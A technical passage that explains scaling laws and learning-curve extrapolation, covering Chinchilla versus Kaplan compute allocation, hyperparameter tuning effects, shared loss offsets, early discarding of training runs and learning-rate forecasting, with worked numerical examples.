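The formula also gives the largest network worth training on a limited data set. In the running example, the data term is 5 points at 1,600 examples. The size term is only 0.5 points for a network with 36 million weights, so a larger network can hardly improve the result.

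Rosenfeld and colleagues kept all hyperparameters fixed while they changed the width of the networks, and they name this as a limitation. Fixing the hyperparameters avoids a search at every size, but the settings may suit some sizes better than others.

### Choosing a model size

Training takes about 6·p·n arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget C, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best size, enlarging the model slightly lowers the size term exactly as much as the loss of data raises the data term. This gives the condition

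b′·a′·p^(−b′) = b·a·n^(−b)

In the running example the exponents are equal, so the two terms are also equal for the best network, which has 225 weights per example. Training a network with 1 million weights on 1,600 examples gives an error of 15 percent. With the same compute, 600,000 weights and 2,667 examples would give 14.7 percent.

Combining the condition with the budget shows how both quantities should grow:

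p ∝ C^(b/(b+b′)) and n ∝ C^(b′/(b+b′))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the best number of tokens per weight stays nearly constant if the two exponents are nearly equal.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues estimated in three ways how the best model size p grows with compute C. They first took the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, which gave p ∝ C^0.50. They then trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best size, which gave C^0.49. Fitting the two-variable formula gave C^0.46.

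They tested the advice at the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. This budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The result confirms that a smaller model with more data was better, but one large run cannot show that 70 billion weights was the best size.

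Estimates of the best model size vary a lot. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives 40 billion weights for Gopher's budget when fitted to one text collection, while their fixed-budget method gives 73 billion on another. The paper also fitted the formula to the second collection, with both exponents equal to 0.353, and the fitted parameters can be used to calculate how much the choice of size matters at this budget.

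| Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.095 | 0.064 | 2.028 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.078 | 0.078 | 2.025 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.048 | 0.127 | 2.044 |

The loss is so flat near its minimum that choosing 40 billion parameters instead of 70 billion wastes only about a tenth of the compute. Choosing 280 billion wastes about half.

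The best model size for training is often larger than the best size for use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that about 20 tokens per weight is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed compute budget. Developers often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

A formula can also recommend a reasonable size and still forecast the loss poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found that the Chinchilla law's forecasts got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grew. One reason may be that the law adds separate terms for model size and data, so the benefit of more data is the same for every model size. *Skaling* tested this by estimating how that benefit changes with model size across 404 language-model runs. It found that increasing size and data together lowered the loss by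 more than the sum of the separate improvements. The additive law was accurate in the middle of the grid of runs but several percent off where a model was very large or very small for its data. At ten times the compute of the measured runs, the tokens per weight recommended by the additive law and the *Skaling* law differed about tenfold.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues preferred larger models

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had concluded that most additional compute should go into size, with p ∝ C^0.73 and n ∝ C^0.27. Ten times the compute would then call for a model about five times as large but less than twice as much data. Their two-variable formula had no offset:

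loss = [(p₀/p)^(b′/b) + n₀/n]^b

They derived the allocation from a related formula that used training steps instead of tokens.

Much of the disagreement comes from how they scheduled the learning rate. By default, a run lasted 250,000 steps, or about 130 billion tokens, and the learning rate declined gradually, reaching zero only at the end. As Hoffmann and colleagues point out, snapshots from earlier in the run therefore had a higher loss than finished shorter runs. The difference matters most at small budgets, where the best runs are short. There it makes small models with long runs look better than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

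The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, had a similar effect. It lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 10 million weights needs only 200 million tokens, so its whole run would have fallen within the warm-up. *Skaling* summarizes later reanalyses that also attribute the gap to the tuning of the optimizer and to how the two teams counted weights and the compute of the last layer.

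Many developers followed the earlier advice. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the Chinchilla allocation reached the same loss with 1.75 times less compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times less for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights.

### How tuning changes the fitted curve

The dispute suggested that small models were a poor guide to large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that the problem was mostly bad tuning. They fitted the two-variable formula to models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million weights, made decisions about the method using models with 67 and 134 million, and tested the forecasts on models with 268 million.

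At each size they drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They trained each configuration on 32 tokens per weight and saved eight snapshots of the model during training. From each snapshot they trained briefly while lowering the learning rate to almost zero, so that each one became a finished run. They kept only the lowest loss for each size and amount of data. Dropping the two smallest amounts of data left 24 points for the fit, from about 3,500 configurations.

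The number of configurations per size made the largest difference:

| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Visible law, imprecise forecasts |
| 256 | Accurate law |

With all the configurations, the forecasts at 268 million weights had a mean squared error of 0.00002, a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. The target models were 8 times as large as the largest in the fit and were trained on 8 times as much data.

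Other choices mattered less, except for lowering the learning rate at the end of training. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by 98 percent, although a rough law was visible without it. Choosing the best configuration separately for each amount of data halved the squared error. Six ways of counting the weights all gave reasonable laws, and forcing the two exponents to be equal made little difference.

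Poor tuning distorts the curve because it affects some model sizes more than others. Among random configurations, 7.9 percent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The best of four random configurations therefore comes this close about 28 percent of the time at the smaller size and 73 percent at the larger. A team that tries four configurations at every size will usually overestimate the best achievable loss most for its smallest models.

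The same thing can happen to a learning curve. Suppose poor tuning in the running example adds 2 points of error at 100 examples, 1 point at 200 and nothing at 400. The curve through the three points then has an exponent of 0.42 and an offset of 4.6 percent, and the forecast for 1,600 examples is an error of 13.3 percent instead of 15 percent.

Lourie and colleagues attribute the falling sensitivity to a fall in γ, the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. If the loss rises quadratically around the best settings, the share of random configurations whose loss is within u of the best is proportional to u^(γ/2). The expected gap between the best of M configurations and the true optimum then shrinks as M^(−2/γ), as long as repeated runs of the same configuration give the same loss. By their calculation, 100 configurations with γ = 2 come as close to the optimum as 14 with γ = 1 or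 about 860 with γ = 3. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as the models grew.

The search is practical because the models are tiny. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. The roughly 3,500 configurations behind the fit took about as much compute as 19 runs at 268 million weights. The search isn't worthwhile for someone who only wants to know the loss at 268 million, where good settings are easier to find, but it is much more worthwhile for a target with many billions of weights.

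Although better tuning made the law visible, estimates of its limit, the offset, were still unreliable for predicting much larger models. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged at larger sizes because their offsets varied greatly.

### Pre-norm and post-norm transformers

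Lourie and colleagues then applied their method to the placement of normalization layers in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Researchers had taken years to settle this design choice. Normalization layers keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. The original transformer places each one after a block's output is added to its input (post-norm), while most later models place it before the block (pre-norm).

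For post-norm they trained 511 configurations with 4 million weights, 512 with 34 million and 128 with 134 million. For pre-norm they trained 128 at each size. Before comparing the losses they made three checks:

- Whether the best results were distributed as one would expect near an optimum. They were for both designs, but over a much narrower range of losses for post-norm.
- Whether good settings became more common with size. They clearly did for pre-norm. For post-norm the improvement was slight, and a large group of configurations remained stuck at a poor loss.
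- Whether models with equal loss performed equally well on tests such as school science questions. They did, whichever design they used.

Pre-norm had the lower loss over the range of sizes tested. Beyond that range, the forecast was that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own offset, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if the two shared one.

The data gave little basis for choosing between these forecasts. In the two-variable formula, a model's size affects the loss only through the sum c + a′·p^(−b′). Three sizes give three such sums, which are just enough to determine c, a′ and b′ for one design but leave no extra data to average out noise. Lourie and colleagues used only two sizes to forecast the loss at 134 million, and many different values of c fit two sizes equally well.

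Which design does better in the long run depends strongly on the offset. Suppose the first design is the running example, with errors of 30 percent at 100 training examples and 20 percent at 400, and the second has errors of 33 and 21 percent. The second design has the higher error at both sizes, but its error falls faster.

| Offset of the second design | Its exponent | Overtakes the first design at |
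|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50 | 1,600 examples |
| 10, the same as the first | 0.53 | 7,800 examples |
| 11 | 0.57 | Never |

All three curves pass through both measurements, so only the assumed offset separates an early victory from none at all.

Lourie and colleagues still recommend pre-norm because it was easier to tune and performed better at the sizes where the fitted laws are most reliable. These reasons are sound for choosing a model not much larger than those they trained, and neither depends on the offset.

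### Models with and without a visual encoder

The main result of *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is a forecast crossing. Most models that read both text and images contain a visual encoder, a separate network already trained on images, which prepares each picture for the language model. An encoder-free model receives the raw pixels and has to learn to interpret them during its own training.

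Chen and colleagues trained both designs at up to 11 sizes on the same data, with an encoder of about 400 million weights. For the loss on text that accompanies images, they used six compute budgets from 10^20 to 10^21 operations. At each budget they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted the six lowest losses of each design with

loss = c + K·C^(−g)

where C is compute, K and g belong to one design, and both designs share the offset c. The exponent g was 0.378 without the encoder and 0.300 with it, and the shared offset was 0.403. On plain text the two designs were almost identical.

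At the largest budget, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute as the models with an encoder to reach the same loss. Their loss fell faster, so the fitted curves cross at 6.1 × 10^21 operations, about six times the largest budget. If both designs train on five times as many tokens as is optimal for their size, the crossing moves to 1.2 × 10^22. These figures leave out the compute used by the encoder, and including it would lower the crossing point. Encoder-free models catch up first on science and mathematics problems, where the pictures are simple, and much later on describing photographs.

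To test the shared offset, Chen and colleagues fixed it at values from 5 to 145 percent of its fitted value and refitted the curves. The encoder-free models had the larger exponent every time. When the offset changed by up to 10 percent in either direction, the curves still crossed between 4.8 × 10^21 and 9.0 × 10^21 operations.

This test changes both offsets together, so they stay equal. A rough calculation from the published exponents suggests that a difference between them would matter much more. At the largest budget, the encoder-free loss is about 0.04 higher. If the encoder-free offset were also 0.04 higher, a tenth of its fitted value, curves through nearly the same measurements would come within about 0.01 of each other and never cross. Chen and colleagues estimated an 80 percent interval for the crossing, from 4.2 × 10^21 to 1.0 × 10^22, but all 4,000 refits behind it assume a common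 offset.

They did fit the designs separately in a check on held-out budgets. Curves fitted to the four smaller budgets forecast the loss at 10^21 operations with an error of −0.01 percent for the encoder-free models and +2.19 percent for the encoder-based ones. The larger error is more than a third of the gap between the designs. If the plus sign means the forecast was too high, as it normally does, the fit made the encoder-based models look worse than they were, which would move the predicted crossing to a smaller budget. A crossing beyond the measured range is plausible, but its position is much less certain than the interval suggests.

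### The case for and against a shared offset

The argument for a shared offset starts from the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. This loss depends on the text and on what the model can see of it, not on the network. Chen and colleagues trained and tested both designs on the same examples, as did Lourie and colleagues, so the premise holds in both comparisons. It would fail if one design saw more of the preceding text than the other, or if the designs split text into different tokens and the researchers compared the loss per token.

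The argument also requires both designs to approach this limit as they grow. A common c is more plausible than a common offset for the learning curves of two fixed networks, because the two-variable formula has a separate term for the error due to a network's size. But training must also find good weights, and many post-norm configurations still had a poor loss at 134 million weights. In the visual comparison, the encoder stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. If the encoder loses details that a larger one would keep, the encoder-based models will level off at a higher loss, and the encoder-free models will overtake them sooner than the shared offset implies.

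The fitted offsets can differ even if the true limits are equal, because the fitted c equals the limit only if the formula remains correct far beyond the data. *Skaling* fitted both the additive law and its own version with one more exponent to the same runs. With the extra exponent, the offset fell from 0.45 to 0.03 in one collection and from 1.75 to 1.14 in another, so at most one value in each pair can be the unpredictability of the text. If c mainly describes how a curve bends over the measured range, it may differ between two designs with the same limit.

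The practical argument against separate offsets is that they are too noisy to be useful. In the running example, the offset from four single runs had a standard error of 3.8 points, so the difference between two such offsets has a standard error of 5.4 points. A true difference of 1 point would be undetectable, and ignoring it would probably make the forecasts more accurate. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that separate offsets could fit differences within the measured range without identifying different limits.

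However, if both curves are assumed to approach the same offset, the design with the larger exponent must eventually be ahead, however far behind it is now. A team that shares the offset to reduce noise should therefore not present the eventual winner as a finding. It should instead fit the curves both with and without a shared offset. If both fits favor the same design at the size the team will train, the assumption does not affect the choice. If they disagree, the team needs a larger run.

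### Choosing training data instead of an architecture

None of this carries over easily to choosing between text collections. When two designs learn from the same text, their losses on that text have the same lower limit. Two collections usually have different limits because some text is more predictable, so a lower loss on its own text does not make a collection better. Scoring both models on a third text avoids this problem, but it favors the model whose training data is more like that text, and this advantage may persist however large the models become. If it does, the first premise for a shared offset no longer holds.

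Lourie and colleagues could compare pre-norm and post-norm by loss because models trained on the same text to the same loss perform about equally well on other tasks. This does not hold when the training text differs, so they exclude the choice of data from their method. A team choosing data has to measure performance on the tasks directly, and small models may do little better than guessing. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably with scale.

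Magnusson and colleagues tested this kind of choice in *DataDecide* (2025). They trained models of many sizes, up to a billion weights, on 25 text collections that differed in source, filtering and removal of duplicates, and repeated the runs with three random seeds. They then measured how often the small models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would produce a billion-weight model that did better on a set of tasks.

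Ranking the collections using only models with 150 million weights put about 80 percent of pairs in the right order. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute. Kielhöfer found similarly that, for classifiers, choosing by the last observed value worked at least as well as choosing by a fitted formula. Extrapolating requires estimating a slope and a limit for each collection, and noise in those estimates can reverse an order that was already correct.

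The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so the ranking at 150 million weights was still wrong for about 60 of them. An extrapolation would justify its extra runs if it identified those pairs without reversing many of the others. Small models were also a better guide when Magnusson and colleagues scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of the share of questions they got right. This probability can rise steadily while a model still chooses the wrong answer, so it reveals differences between collections at sizes where all the models have near-chance accuracy.

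## Choosing hyperparameters by extrapolation

Teams use extrapolation in three ways when they tune a network. They forecast how an unfinished run will end and stop it if they expect a poor result. They find the best settings at several small scales and extrapolate from them to choose settings for a larger scale. Some also treat an odd-looking learning curve as a sign that the network is badly tuned.

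### Stopping a run that is unlikely to win

A search for good hyperparameters may train hundreds of networks, most of them poor. A person watching the training curves can often spot a bad run early and cancel it. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) automated this judgment in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*.

Their program measures a network's accuracy on validation data at regular intervals and forecasts its accuracy at the last epoch. No single formula describes all training curves, so the program adds up eleven, each with its own weight:

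f(t) = w₁·f₁(t) + … + w₁₁·f₁₁(t)

Here t is the time since training began. One of the eleven is the power law with an offset, written for accuracy and time instead of error and training examples. With the weights, the parameters of each formula and the amount of noise, the model has 48 unknowns. A convolutional network provided two measurements per epoch, or 60 by the first forecast after 30 epochs, so many different curves could fit about equally well. The program therefore works with a large sample of plausible curves instead of the single best fit:

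1. It excludes negative weights and any curve that ends lower than it starts.
2. It draws curves by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the parameter values that spends more time where the curve fits the measurements better.
3. For each curve, it calculates the probability that the final accuracy will beat the best run so far, allowing for noise, and averages these probabilities.
4. If the average is below 5 percent, it stops the run and gives the search program the expected final error in place of a measured one. Otherwise it lets the network train for another 30 epochs and repeats the calculation.

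To illustrate the rule, suppose a run is due to last 1,600 steps and the best run so far ended with an error of 14 percent. The new run has an error of 30 percent after 100 steps and 20 percent after 400. Assume that the only plausible curves are the three from earlier sections that pass through these two points, now with steps on the horizontal axis, and that the noise is 0.43 percentage points.

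| Exponent | Forecast at 1,600 steps | Chance of beating 14 | Weight at step 400 | Weight at step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.4 | 92% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 1% | 50% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 16.7 | 0% | 25% | 34% |

At step 400, the chance of beating the best run's 14 percent error is 0.25·0.92 + 0.5·0.01, or about 23 percent, so training continues. A rule based only on the middle curve would have stopped the run, because that curve ends at 15 percent. At step 800, the three curves predict errors of 16.4, 17.1 and 17.9 percent, and the measured error is 17.5 percent, which makes the lowest curve very unlikely. The chance of beating 14 percent falls to 2 percent, so the program stops the run after half its steps and reports an expected final error of 15.6 percent.

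Domhan and colleagues combined the rule with two existing search programs. The rule cut the average search from 40 to 18 hours on a version of CIFAR-10 prepared for fully connected networks. On handwritten digits, the search reached 1 percent error in about 60 percent of the usual time. Their largest search, over deep convolutional networks with 48 hyperparameters, took 8 days on four processors. They estimated that this search would have taken more than 20 days without the rule, but they ran it only once.

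### Learning to extrapolate from invented curves

Markov chain Monte Carlo is slow, which matters if a program has to forecast after every epoch. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a neural network called LC-PFN. A prior-data fitted network trains on synthetic data and then forecasts without further fitting.

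Their program generates each training curve by drawing random parameters and weights for three formulas, one of them the power law with an offset. It adds up the formulas, adds a little noise, and discards the curve if it leaves the range from 0 to 1 or ends lower than it starts. It then cuts the curve at a random epoch. LC-PFN receives the part before the cut and assigns probabilities to 1,000 ranges of accuracy at each later epoch. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability LC-PFN assigned to the true value.

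Many invented curves begin almost identically, so the beginning of a curve does not determine the rest. The network minimizes its average loss by giving each outcome a probability equal to its frequency among the curves that start this way. Those frequencies are the Bayesian forecast that the random walk approximates by sampling. Training on 10 million invented curves took about eight hours, and the trained network makes a forecast in one pass.

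Given the first tenth of each new synthetic curve, LC-PFN assigned higher probability to the true continuation than the best version of the random walk did. LC-PFN took 0.05 seconds per forecast, compared with 103 seconds for the random walk. A smaller network took 0.006 seconds and was slightly more accurate than the random walk.

Adriaensen and colleagues then used LC-PFN with the 5 percent rule on 53 tasks with recorded training curves. On 45 tasks, the search reached the same quality two to six times faster than a search that trained every network to the end. It failed on all three tasks from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image networks. Their training curves have an inflection point that none of the invented curves had. Stopping after several epochs without improvement also failed on these tasks.

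The failure comes from an assumption both methods make, that the rest of a run will continue the shape of its beginning. If the learning rate drops late in training, the error can fall quickly where the fitted curve levels off, so the program may stop a run that would have reached the lowest error. The remedy is to include such curves among the invented ones.

### Pausing runs instead of stopping them

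Permanently stopping a run because of a wrong forecast can discard a good configuration. *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) saves unfinished networks so that training can resume later. Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose what to try next. The freeze-thaw version chooses after every epoch whether to continue an old run or start a new one.

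Their statistical model has two levels. A Gaussian process, which describes a distribution over smooth functions, relates the hyperparameters to the final loss, so similar settings should end at similar losses. Each run then has its own Gaussian process for the way its loss approaches that final value. This second process assumes a mixture of exponential declines e^(−λt), with rates λ drawn from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. The covariance between the losses at times t and t′ is then

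k(t, t′) = ∫ e^(−λt)·e^(−λt′) ψ(λ) dλ = β^α/(t + t′ + β)^α

where ψ is the density of the gamma distribution. The average of these exponentials is β^α/(t + β)^α, which at large t is a power law with exponent α.

Treating the runs as independent once their final values are known greatly reduces computation. With N runs of T epochs each, a single model of all the measurements would take on the order of N³T³ operations, while the two-level model takes on the order of N³ + T³ + NT². For 100 runs of 100 epochs, that is about 3 million operations instead of a trillion.

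After each epoch, the program selects the ten unfinished runs and three new settings with the highest expected improvement in final loss over the best so far. For each candidate, it simulates several possible results of one more epoch and calculates how much each result would reduce the uncertainty about which candidate will end up best. It then trains the candidate with the largest average reduction. It uses this second criterion because expected improvement alone would always select a new setting.

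Swersky and colleagues found better settings in fewer epochs than ordinary Bayesian optimization did on logistic regression, a topic model and a recommender system, none of which was a deep network. They told Domhan and colleagues that the method did not yet work well for deep networks, possibly because exponential declines describe those networks' training curves poorly.

Prior-data fitted networks have since replaced the Gaussian processes. In 2024, Rakotoarison and colleagues introduced FT-PFN, which takes the hyperparameters and partial curves of all the runs together as input. Its successor, *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026), has 1.28 million parameters, compared with 14.7 million for FT-PFN. FT-PFN has ten fixed slots for hyperparameters, whereas ICICLE encodes them as a set and can handle up to 128. The synthetic curves used to train ICICLE also include categorical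 settings, occasional large errors, rounded values and runs that collapse.

Fredsgaard and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the best result found and the best available, as a share of the range from worst to best. ICICLE and FT-PFN had similar average regret throughout searches of 1,000 steps on three collections with 87 tasks in total. Both ended with very little regret, so there was little room for a difference between them. On 86 further image tasks with 33 hyperparameters, ICICLE's average regret was 0.103, compared with 0.133 for Quick-Tune, a method trained on related tasks. The 95 percent interval for the improvement was 0.006 to 0.056, and the advantage was clear only on the group of tasks with the longest time budget.

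### When to end the whole search

Most of these searches run until they use up a fixed budget. In *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (October 2026), Vu, Choi and colleagues instead aim to maximize the best accuracy found minus a penalty of λ for each epoch used. At each step, their simple rule trains the run whose next epoch has the largest expected improvement over the best accuracy so far, and it ends the search when no expected improvement exceeds λ.

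Suppose the best accuracy so far is 85 percent and the penalty λ for each epoch is 0.1 points. A run with a 10 percent chance of reaching 87 percent at its next epoch, and otherwise no chance of beating 85, has an expected improvement of 0.2 points, so it is worth continuing. With a 3 percent chance, the expected improvement is 0.06 points, so the run is not worth another epoch. Vu and colleagues proved that, if the statistical model is correct, this rule does at least as well on average as ending the search immediately. The expected number of further epochs is also at most the remaining room for improvement divided by λ, which is 15 / 0.1 = 150 in this example.

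The rule can end a search too early because it looks only one epoch ahead. Suppose the best run so far is at 85 percent and another is at 80, gaining 3 points per epoch. One more epoch would bring the second run to 83, which is still below 85. Two more would bring it to 86, a gain of 1 point for a penalty of 0.2. Vu and colleagues correct for this by looking two epochs ahead before ending the search. This would still miss a run at 78 percent that needs three epochs to take the lead.

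On recorded training curves, the correction helped on two of three benchmarks when the penalty per epoch was low. When the penalty was high, the simple rule did about as well in most cases. When the team used the correction with the statistical models of two published methods, including FT-PFN, it saved epochs but reached lower accuracies.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look further ahead in *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*. Their program considers every possible number of additional epochs for each run and picks the option with the largest expected gain after subtracting a penalty for the extra training, so it could find the run that needs three more epochs. Users who cannot say how much accuracy would justify more training can compare pairs of outcomes, such as 84 percent after 50 epochs and 86 percent after 200. About 30 comparisons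 are enough to estimate the trade-off if its general form is known.

### Discarding after one epoch

In 2024 Egele, Mohr and colleagues tested a much simpler approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Early Discarding After One Epoch in Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization*. It trains every candidate for one epoch, then trains only the few with the best validation results to the end. They found that curve extrapolation offered little or no improvement over discarding candidates after a fixed number of epochs, and neither did successive halving, which drops the worst candidates in several rounds.

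Training 200 candidates for 100 epochs each takes 20,000 epochs. Training each candidate for one epoch and then fully training the best three takes about 500. A search that stops runs by extrapolation would have to find a clearly better network to justify using thousands more epochs. The comparisons that made LC-PFN look so efficient don't show whether it does, because they tested it against training every network to the end and against stopping after several epochs without improvement, but not against the one-epoch search.

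The result resembles Kielhöfer's finding that the last observed value ranks classifiers at least as well as a fitted formula in most conditions. Many hyperparameter settings are so poor that one epoch is enough to reject them without a forecast. One epoch is a worse guide when the remaining candidates are close, or when a setting that learns slowly at first ends up best, as can happen with learning rates.

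### Predicting the best learning rate at a larger scale

Searching for the best hyperparameters of a large language model at full size is too expensive, so a team has to forecast them from smaller runs. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They trained models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion weights at six or seven learning rates each, from 0.00008 to 0.002. Every run processed about 120 billion tokens at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up.

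Their forecast has three stages. First they fit the power law with an offset to the loss of each run as a function of tokens processed, and extend it to about 220 billion. For each model size and number of tokens, they then fit a parabola to the losses:

loss = L_min + C·(log η − log η*)²

where η is the learning rate and η* is the best one. Finally, they fit a formula to all the values of η*, which gives

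η* ∝ p^(−0.22)·n^(−0.35)

for a model with p weights and n training tokens. Twice as many weights therefore lower the best learning rate by 14 percent, and twice as many tokens lower it by 22 percent. For a model with 4 billion weights, the study gives a best rate of 0.00056 at 120 billion tokens. The formula lowers this to about 0.00034 at 500 billion.

The curves in the first stage are training curves, since the points on each come from one continuing run. To check them, Zhou and colleagues continued runs of models with 2 billion weights to 200 billion tokens at four learning rates. Curves fitted up to 120 billion tokens predicted the later losses well at three of the rates but poorly at 0.00008. The researchers attribute the failure to slow learning. At such a low rate the model changes so little per token that its loss had not begun to level off by 120 billion tokens, so the fitted curve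 kept falling steeply.

The offset can be estimated only from a curve's bend. Suppose the error of a slow run falls from 30 to 26 to 22 percent as the number of steps doubles twice. The drops are equal, so there is no bend, and the natural forecast after two more doublings is 14 percent. But the curve could start to level off right after the last measurement, which can't be predicted from these three points. If it does, and each drop is 1.41 times smaller than the one before, the error after those two doublings is 17.2 percent.

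Such a mistake can also shift the forecast of the best learning rate. Suppose three learning rates, each double the last, have true losses of 2.12, 2.10 and 2.12, so the middle one is best. If the forecast loss for the lowest rate is 0.01 too low, the minimum of the fitted parabola moves to a rate 11 percent lower. The shift is smaller with six or seven rates, and near the minimum it hardly raises the loss. A team can still avoid it by leaving out rates whose curves have not begun to bend.

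The team also used the first 120 billion tokens of a training run to forecast the loss of a model with 4 billion weights at 500 billion tokens. The forecast was 2.066 and the measured loss was 2.070. That is accurate for an extrapolation factor of about 4, but it is a single run at a well-chosen learning rate, where the method works best.

The 26 small runs in the search took about 1.1 times as much compute as training the largest model in the study, which has 12 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, assuming compute is proportional to tokens times the weights in use. A team would therefore save no compute by running this search for one such model. The search is worthwhile if the formula still holds for much larger models or if the team can reuse it many times.

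The dependence on n also matters for discarding candidates early. If the formula held over a hundredfold range, the best learning rate after 1 percent of training would be about five times the best rate at the end, so a search that discards candidates at that point would favor rates that are too high. The factor of five is a rough guide at best, because Zhou and colleagues fitted the formula only between 80 and 220 billion tokens.

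### Keeping the best learning rate fixed

A team can set up its networks so that the best learning rate stays the same as the width grows, instead of forecasting how it changes. Yang, Hu and colleagues introduced a method for this, µTransfer, in 2022. It rescales the initial weights and learning rate of each part of a network according to the network's width, so that every part keeps learning at a useful pace. When the width doubles, for example, the method halves the learning rate of the hidden layers and the variance of their initial weights. The team searches for the best base learning rate on one small model and uses it for the large one.

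µTransfer needs no fitted trend across model sizes, which removes one source of error. But the original version covers only width. The best rate also changes with depth, weight decay and the amount of data, and each of these needs its own rule. For data, Zhou and colleagues used a rule that divides the learning rate by the square root of the increase in tokens.

They compared the extrapolated learning rate with the one from µTransfer on models with 4 and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the models with the extrapolated rate did better on multiple-choice tests in English and Chinese. The smaller models then trained on another 100 billion tokens of better data with a falling learning rate. After that, the model with the extrapolated rate scored 43.5 percent in English and 42.8 percent in Chinese, compared with 42.2 and 40.6 percent for the µTransfer model.

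To find the reason, Zhou and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for four parts of the network, which gave almost no improvement over a single rate. Their models normalize some of the values inside the attention layers. Without this step, those values grew with width, as the theory behind µTransfer predicts. Modern architectures may therefore have removed much of the problem that µTransfer was designed to solve.

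The comparison does not isolate transfer across widths. The model with 4 billion weights differed from its small counterpart in both width and amount of data, and the larger model also differed in depth, so the rules for data or depth could be at fault. Each method also had only one full run at each size.

In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (November 2026) take an intermediate approach. They tune the learning rate on small models and divide it by the square root of the number of training steps, a rule from convex optimization theory. They also keep the number of tokens per weight fixed. The training curves of different models then have nearly the same shape after rescaling, so they can forecast a larger model's whole curve from the curves of small ones. They used models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion weights to predict the loss of a 7-billion-weight model to within 0.5 percent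 throughout training.

Their square-root rule agrees fairly well with the fitted formula of Zhou and colleagues. If weights and tokens grow in proportion, the two exponents in the formula add up to 0.57, while the square-root rule gives 0.5 for a fixed batch size. For a model ten times as large, the formula divides the learning rate by 3.7 and the square-root rule divides it by 3.2. The agreement is encouraging because the rules have different origins, but it may be partly luck, since Zhou and colleagues studied a constant learning rate, which the theory behind the square-root rule excludes.

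A team can test its rule on one model of intermediate size by training it at the predicted learning rate, at half that rate, and at twice that rate. The three runs show whether the loss is lowest near the predicted rate.

### Does an odd exponent reveal bad tuning?

Hestness and colleagues treated departures from a power law as a reason to keep tuning, and Hoiem and colleagues suggested that an exponent far from 0.5 may be a sign of poorly chosen hyperparameters. This check is attractive because it would take no extra work once a team has fitted the learning curve, but it can work only if bad tuning changes the exponent by more than noise does.

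The next table adds tuning errors to the running example at 100, 200 and 400 examples and fits the curve again, without any noise.

| Extra error at the three sizes | Fitted exponent | Fitted offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 2, 2 and 2 points | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| 2, 1 and 0 points | 0.42 | 4.6 |
| 0, 1 and 2 points | 0.63 | 16.2 |

A network that is equally badly tuned at every training size still has a normal exponent. The exponent changes only if the effect of the bad tuning varies with training size, and then by about 0.1.

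Noise moves the fitted exponent much further. With single runs at these three sizes and an error of 0.43 points in each, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.31. A rule that flags a network whenever the exponent differs from 0.5 by more than 0.2 would flag a perfectly tuned one about half the time. Adding a fourth run at 50 examples reduces the standard error to 0.11, but mistuning that rises evenly from zero at 50 examples to 2 points at 400 then shifts the exponent by only about 0.06.

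A team would need around 24 runs at each of the three sizes to detect the shift from 0.50 to 0.63. It could learn more from one additional run at 400 examples with a different learning rate. If the new rate removes the 2 points of extra error, the improvement is more than three times the standard error of the difference.

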